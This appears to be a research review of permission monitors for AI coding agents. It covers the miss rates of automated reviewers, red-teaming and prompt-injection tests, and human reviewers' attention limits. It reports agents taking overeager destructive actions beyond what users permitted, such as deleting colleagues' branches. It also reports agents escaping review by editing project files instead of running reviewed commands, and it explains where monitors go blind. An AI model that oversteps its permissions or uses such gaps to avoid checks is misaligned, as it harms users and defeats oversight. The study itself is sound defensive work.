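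On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent sessions for testing monitors, the reviewer scored 96.1%. It received credit for a session if it would have rejected at least one action. This is easier than catching every harmful action, and the reviewer could receive credit for a rejection that comes after the damage.

The published figures for the two systems look similar enough to invite a comparison.

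| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

This evidence does not show that either system is better. Auto-review seems to block harmless actions more often, but its denials are only 0.07% of all the agent's actions, because most actions never reach it. Anthropic says its 10,000 tool calls are real traffic from employees, but does not say whether they include calls that skip review. Each company chose its own overeager cases, which are real for one system and synthetic for the other. In any case, 9.7% is within the confidence interval for auto mode.

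Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator it commissioned, ran both systems on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with neither the sandbox nor the reviewer.

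The comparison therefore mostly measures how well the models resist prompt injection. The repeated runs also add less evidence than the same number of new scenarios would. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of new scenarios that would succeed. Anthropic notes that, shortly before these results appeared, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

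### The retest with Apollo Research

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial to find weaknesses in auto mode. Apollo's testers inserted synthetic harmful behaviour into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples that the reviewer had missed. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's environment, such as whether a repository was public and what unsaved work it held. Anthropic also added rules for handling secret and confidential data.

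Apollo then tested the new version on a set that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across this set and the examples Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The separate set is the more convincing evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the reviewer to fit it, whereas the overall fall to 7% includes examples it could have fitted. If the miss rate on the separate set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new cases. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attacks. It also doesn't give the effect of the changes on wrong blocks, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from a better reviewer and how much from a stricter one. A real improvement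 is plausible, because the added information lets the reviewer distinguish, for example, an upload to a private repository from the same upload to a public one.

Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real overeager actions could still be harder to catch, since an agent trying to help shows few signs of bad intent.

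Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes some of the design problems that the trial raised. One is when to intervene. A monitor that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop harmless work, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to catch it. Another is how to get a user's informed consent without interrupting an agent that may work for days. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when companies release new versions of their monitors, which may happen separately from the release of new AI models.

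These changes limit how long any test result remains useful, and the 17% miss rate from March describes an earlier reviewer than the one most people now use. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending private data to an outside destination. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic made it the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, whatever the plan. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

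### A test with ambiguous requests

In tests by Anthropic and its partners, the full reviewer had miss rates between 5.7% and 17%, including 11% in an experiment that also tested people. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% in April 2026. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's general aim was clear but the permitted targets could be hard to identify. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's own job for that ticket but not a colleague's job with a similar name.

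The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to change. They ran Claude Code in an isolated copy of the systems and recorded 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model then labelled each action according to the list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

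| Actions | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the reviewer | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The 51 harmful edits that the reviewer never received explain part of the gap from Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, and the test stored the list of jobs and files inside the project, so the agent could remove an item without review by editing the list. It often did this when it couldn't find the usual command. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, because the agent was using the tool it had.

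The size of this gap depends heavily on the test's design. In many real systems, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a job on a server. It could in a project whose files control live infrastructure, and there the assumption that users can safely check edits later is wrong. Of the 51 harmful edits, 49 came from the task of removing stored files. On the other tasks, the reviewer missed 37 of 58 harmful actions, or 64%.

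Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic collected overeager actions from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. They also counted every action on a forbidden target as harmful, whether it affected a minor test job or a live service. They stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different workloads.

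Even so, the reviewer did poorly on the actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on this set a block was no evidence of harm. In Anthropic's figures, a harmful action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one. The overall rates on this set make the reviewer look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the wrong blocks came from requests to restart services, where the agent added to the count by retrying blocked commands one at a time. For job cancellation, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 harmful actions and only 6 of 57 harmless ones.

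The branch deletions directly test Anthropic's own example, and all of them reached the reviewer. It allowed 17 of the 22 harmful deletions and blocked 2 of the 10 harmless ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it relied on how broad a command looked, since it rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch that belonged to somebody else. It would have needed information about who owned the branch to detect that mistake, and it doesn't receive the tool results that might contain it.

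The reviewer was stricter when an error would affect a live or shared system. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. In these cases, asking would supply the missing fact about what the user meant, which further analysis of the command can't provide.

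Auto mode made little difference to the outcomes of whole tasks. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks. With one run per prompt, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. The test also used only one agent model, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the context it lacked.

Prompts that state what the user permits can make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compares pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the prompt states what the user consents to. Removing that statement raised the share of Claude Code runs with overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The 17.1% measures how often the agent overstepped, and its closeness to auto mode's 17% miss rate is a coincidence. But a test that spells out every permission will contain fewer of the cases that are hardest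 for auto mode.

### Commands whose text doesn't reveal their effects

A reviewer can also understand the user's request and still not know what a command will do. Programmers use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but it follows instructions stored in the project, and in some projects those may delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

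With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer wrongly blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins. In a separate set of 682 coding tasks with a wider range of dangers, 14.8% ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used Anthropic's rules and two-stage process, but neither the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, nor the agent was an Anthropic model, so these aren't results for Anthropic's complete system. They left out Auto-review because most of the harmful actions would never have reached it in its default sandbox.

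The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. With Caper in place of auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code, and the same agent and reviewer models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the wider set. Wrong blocks of the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

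Wu and colleagues also ran a comparison outside Claude Code to isolate the value of the report. They gave the same reviewer model the full conversation, with and without additional information about the command's effects.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
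| Conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer prevented harm mostly by treating every tool as suspect, and it blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Predictions of the effects reduced the harm but not the wrong blocks, because it was still uncertain what the tool would do. Observing the effects let the reviewer distinguish most of the dangerous tools from their safe counterparts, which changing the threshold could not do.

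The advantage is likely to be smaller in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues built the hidden-tool tasks themselves, and every harmful tool in them changed a file that the task gave it no reason to touch. A report of a command's effects makes that kind of harm easy to spot, but if a command deleted eleven branches, the report can't show whether the user wanted to keep them. Running the command first also works only when the sandbox can contain its effects. If a command must contact a live service, either the reply has to be simulated or the reviewer has to decide before seeing what the command does. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a verdict, plus about half a second of sandbox time for each command it allowed.

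## Experiments on people who look for rare dangers

An automated reviewer's miss rate is hard to judge without knowing the miss rate of the people it replaces. Anthropic measured both in an experiment it published in August 2026.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered an AI agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

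Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

### What the testers caught that auto mode missed

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that it allowed 6 that testers refused. The other counts can be derived from these two.

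| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command on its own, together they would have stopped 943 commands. The testers would have added only 0.6 percentage points to auto mode's catch rate.

If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, perhaps because the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less alarming to people. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one unusual command could account for much of the difference.

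Auto mode could instead send each command it would block to the tester for a final decision. If the testers answered as they did in the experiment, this would stop only 137 of the 1,053 commands, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. That estimate is probably too low, because people may take more care over a command that a monitor has flagged, and they would see far fewer prompts. But an operator who replaces automatic blocks with prompts is relying on that extra care.

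### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic ran this comparison of its own product while preparing to make it the default. Sampling error is small (the 95% confidence interval for the testers' refusal rate is about 12% to 16%), so the main doubts are about the study's design.

The testers had no code of their own at risk. People might read more carefully when a mistake could destroy their own work, or less carefully when they are busy and used to the tool. How much the testers knew about programming is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

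The experiment didn't test ambiguous requests or careful review by an expert who knows the system, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A program that looks for danger is well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. But when the question is whose branches an agent may delete, the user knows what the request meant. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode allowed most of the harmful actions in such cases, though no comparable figure exists for people answering the same prompts.

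Anthropic's account also gives no figure for the harmless prompts that testers refused. Without it, we can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were simply reluctant to refuse anything. *Beyond detection rate* raises the same objection to studies of attention that report only the share of targets people detect. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring sensitivity, written d′:

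d′ = z(share of dangerous prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the person refuses dangerous and harmless prompts equally often. If the testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, their d′ was about 1.2. At 5% it was about 0.5, and at 13.6% it would have been 0.

Reviewers may refuse few commands because they are tired, expect nothing to be wrong, or distrust alarms that have often been false. Psychologists have studied these causes for decades, mostly with simpler tasks than approving commands.

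### Tiredness over a long watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a test in which people watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes sessions of more than two hours in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive.

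Psychologists call the decline in detections over a long watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on it. In the experiments Mackworth published in 1948, the decline was clear after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

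Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some experiments found a fall in d′, meaning that people became worse at telling signals from everything else. In others, d′ held steady and people only became less willing to report a signal. Klein and Feltmate add that a person may temporarily stop attending to the display, by looking away or daydreaming. These lapses reduce both correct and false reports, so they are hard to distinguish from the other explanations.

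The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like a vigilance decrement, but the evidence is weaker than Mackworth's. He followed the same people through a session, whereas each of Anthropic's testers was shown only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty of them, and their haste could explain part of the fall.

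Even if tiredness caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. If every tester had been as careful as those who saw the command early, about 83% would still have approved it. Breaks, shorter review sessions and fewer prompts are reasonable remedies for tiredness, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating people between tasks. But on these figures, none of these measures would raise refusals much above 17%.

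### Expecting nothing to be wrong

People also miss rare things when they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

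Signals in a vigilance task appear briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the pictures in a screening task stay in view until the person moves on. A permission prompt also stays in view until the person responds, so the prevalence effect found in screening tasks is a closer comparison than the results of vigilance tasks.

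Other researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, weapons in X-rayed bags, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security staff showed it too, so experience doesn't remove it.

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people reported fewer of them and also made fewer false reports. They seem to have become less willing to report one, as people would if they didn't expect to find any.

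Mind wandering may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting thoughts. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because it is hard to concentrate on a task in which little happens.

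*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the effect. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only change that raised detection was adding a burst of trials, with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, among the ordinary trials. It also raised false alarms, which is expected if it makes people more willing to report a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also weakened the effect.

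If expectation is the cause, reviewers need to see harmful actions more often. An operator can arrange this by planting examples or removing harmless prompts. The monitor in the earlier example raises the share of harmful actions among those a reviewer sees from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, but 1 in 50 is still in the range where people in the search experiments missed many targets.

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while people in the search experiment missed 30% of the rarest targets. Rarity alone can't explain the testers' results. One likely reason for the difference is that the searchers only had to look for the target, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task.

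*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers can expect success even when errors are common. In the experiment, 36 programmers used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two had a defect that the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

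A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole session, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

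They improved during the session, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect. The researchers had shown them the results of the first half, so feedback may have helped, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, but practice may have helped too.

### Distrust of the alarm

A reviewer who knows that agents do harm may still ignore an alert because the monitor has so often been wrong. Axelsson expected this cry-wolf effect in intrusion detection.

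Anthropic's experiment doesn't test whether false alerts make people distrust later ones, because a permission prompt isn't an alarm. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission for many routine actions, so a prompt doesn't indicate that anything looks wrong. To measure distrust, researchers would have to show several groups the same dangerous actions and vary only the share of the other actions that trigger false alerts.

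Even then, it would be hard to tell whether reviewers approved dangerous actions because they distrusted the monitor or because they expected harm to be rare. When reviewers see only alerts, and only 2% of those are correct, both explanations are plausible. One solution would be to tell half the reviewers that a more accurate monitor had replaced the old one, without changing the mix of alerts. If they then refused more of the dangerous actions than the other half did, distrust must have been part of the problem.

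The nearest evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on kinds of warning. The researchers gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with an agent's help. An attacker had compromised each agent, for example with a hidden note in a résumé. One group saw a single notice at the start, another saw a small warning beside every answer, and a third got a pop-up that stopped their work when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

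People noticed 8.6% of the attacks with the notice, 20% with the constant warning and 25% with the pop-up. The improvement is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the smaller figures are right, the gap between the constant warning and the pop-up could easily be due to chance.

The pop-up helped most where the warning was easy to check. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6% to 40% with a cover letter and from 10% to 50% with a web search. With travel bookings and email, which took more effort to check, it rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack said they trusted the system more because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well protected, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect.

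If distrust turns out to be important, resting the reviewers won't help. The operator would have to reduce false alarms, or show evidence with each alert so that reviewers can quickly tell whether the alert is real.

### Clearer explanations

Even alert, suspicious reviewers can make the wrong decision if the prompt doesn't give them enough information. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

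In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people do with more information. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

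Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt. The table gives their results, with d′ calculated from the pooled answers.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
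| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

The volunteers became somewhat more willing to refuse as they got more information, but d′ also rose, which means they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. The two fullest prompts also took the volunteers about twice as long as the short description, and they rated those prompts much more demanding.

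Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong one costs. Suppose a flagged action has a 2% chance of doing $5,000 of harm. Replacing the short description with the fullest prompt then prevents about $31 of expected harm. The extra wrong refusals cost about 30 cents if each costs $5, but about $29 if each costs $500.

Real reviewers would probably refuse less often than these volunteers, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. If Anthropic's testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, their d′ was close to that of the volunteers who saw a short description. Those volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, while the testers refused 13.6%. The tasks differed in many ways, but two groups that are similarly good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse very different shares of the harmful ones if only one group expects danger.

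Easier reading can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned a web agent's record of its work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly changed. Participants who missed an error with the new design were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old design. In an earlier round with other designs, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

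Watching an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with misleading default settings. Together, the people and agents avoided more of these tricks, but the people tended to look only where the agent was working and became less aware of the tricks.

### Fewer prompts and forced delays

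Showing reviewers fewer prompts should make them less tired. If the removed prompts are mostly harmless, it should also make reviewers expect harm more often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

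One group approved every action. In the second, a language model let 8 actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group set a rule (allow, ask or never) in advance for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions refused when prompted | 60% | 54% | 33% |
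| Excessive actions stopped in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people the model asked saw only 10 prompts, 70% of them for excessive actions, yet they refused no more of those actions than the people who saw all 18. This is weak evidence against reducing prompts, because 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone and excessive actions were common in every group. Developers may answer hundreds of prompts in a session, most of them for harmless actions.

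The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, putting off most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Selection explains some of this, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, but the group also stopped fewer excessive actions in total. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

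Not all the approvals were mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users might welcome it. Counting every unrequested action as excessive therefore makes people look more careless than they are.

Little evidence supports a forced delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for ten seconds. Slower answers didn't help people find rare targets in the visual search experiments. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they chose how long to spend. They may have taken longer because they noticed something wrong and had to repair it.

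A delay might still stop people from clicking by reflex, which the search experiments didn't test, but it can't give them information they lack. Someone who spends ten more seconds looking at a command to delete eleven branches still doesn't know which of them contain a colleague's unmerged work.

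## Usage records from deployed coding agents

Unlike the experiment on testers, usage records cover people working on real projects, though they seldom show which of the approved actions did harm.

### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

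Careful and careless users can both approve almost every permission prompt, so an overall approval rate doesn't distinguish them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a user who judges every prompt correctly approves 99.9% of them, while a user who refuses 3% at random without reading any approves 97%.

Nobody has published the share of permission prompts that are for harmful actions, but irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to examine about a million tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public API. The model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If permission prompts had the same mix, a user who refused every irreversible action and approved everything else would approve 99.2% of prompts. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a file, so irreversible actions probably make up a larger share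 of its prompts.

It's also unclear why refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes, but not that they would refuse many more commands if they read them properly. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, and little work is lost if they do so before the agent starts. A command that runs the project's tests gives them much less to disagree with.

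Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. Of these, 65% said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% when it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The most common problems are therefore ones that a plan can reveal. The high rejection rate for plans shows that developers use plans to steer the work, but it does not show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

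### How closely developers say they read prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

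If people do this, a high approval rate can hide careful decisions about the few prompts that matter. Someone who approves 900 routine prompts unread, then studies another 100 and refuses 30 of them, has an approval rate of 97%.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives less reason for confidence. In it, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

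Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most had no other routine way to find harm that leaves no trace in the code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely.

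Both surveys rely on people to describe their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent finished too quickly.

### Allow rules and switched-off checks

Users can also write rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs.

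Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the percentages are of all active users, but about half did if they are of rule writers.

At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among OpenAI's staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person's settings always allowed a command that starts Codex with its own checks off.

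The 97% approval rate applies only to the prompts that users still see. If a user's rules cover 90% of commands and the user refuses 3% of the rest, the user refuses only 0.3% of all commands.

Asking about more actions can therefore lead to less review. If a quarter of sessions have no checks and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, even perfect reviewers in the other sessions would stop only 75% of harmful actions. An automated reviewer with 83% recall, as in Anthropic's early test on overeager actions, would stop more if users left it on.

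Harmful actions may not be equally common, though, because some people may switch off the checks only where the agent can do little damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically. That is 28%, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether these sessions are more dangerous than others, because the reports aren't a random sample and some involve agents other than Claude Code.

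### From 720 interruptions to 3

A sandbox and an automated reviewer can remove most approval prompts without removing all the checks. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions shows how much each contributes. The reviewer judged 720 of the actions and denied 7. The table compares the number of interruptions under four arrangements, two of which are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Interruptions per 10,000 actions |
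|---|---|
| The user approves every action (hypothetical) | 10,000 |
| The user approves only actions outside the sandbox | 720 |
| A program reviews those actions, and the agent asks the user after every denial (hypothetical) | 7 |
| A program reviews those actions, and the agent may first look for another way | 3 |

The sandbox removes 93% of the possible interruptions, and the reviewer removes 99% of the rest. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic has reported that sandboxing alone cut the number of Claude Code prompts by 84%, because sandboxed commands were approved automatically.

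The drop from 720 interruptions to 3 is a 240-fold reduction, and Trębacz and colleagues put the general figure at roughly 200-fold. They caution that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and how the operator has set up the sandbox. The ratio is also imprecise because it rests on a count of only 3. If the snapshot were a random sample, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 80-fold to more than 1,000-fold. Anyone who had already allowed every Python command would have started from fewer than 720 interruptions.

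If people were interrupted less often, they could review each prompt more carefully. Reviewing 720 prompts for ten seconds each takes two hours, while reviewing 3 prompts for five minutes each takes fifteen minutes.

The snapshot is not evidence of safety, because it doesn't include how many approved actions were harmful. If all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests, as it did in OpenAI's test on overeager actions, it would have missed roughly 0.8 harmful requests in the snapshot. At that rate, it would miss roughly 80 a day at a company whose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day. The estimate would be lower if some of the denials were mistakes, and it excludes any harm inside the sandbox.

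Operators can also choose to have a person asked more often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. At the same approval rate, about 72 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would have gone to a person.

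### From approving actions to interrupting the agent

Users can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic examined how this changes with experience among people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

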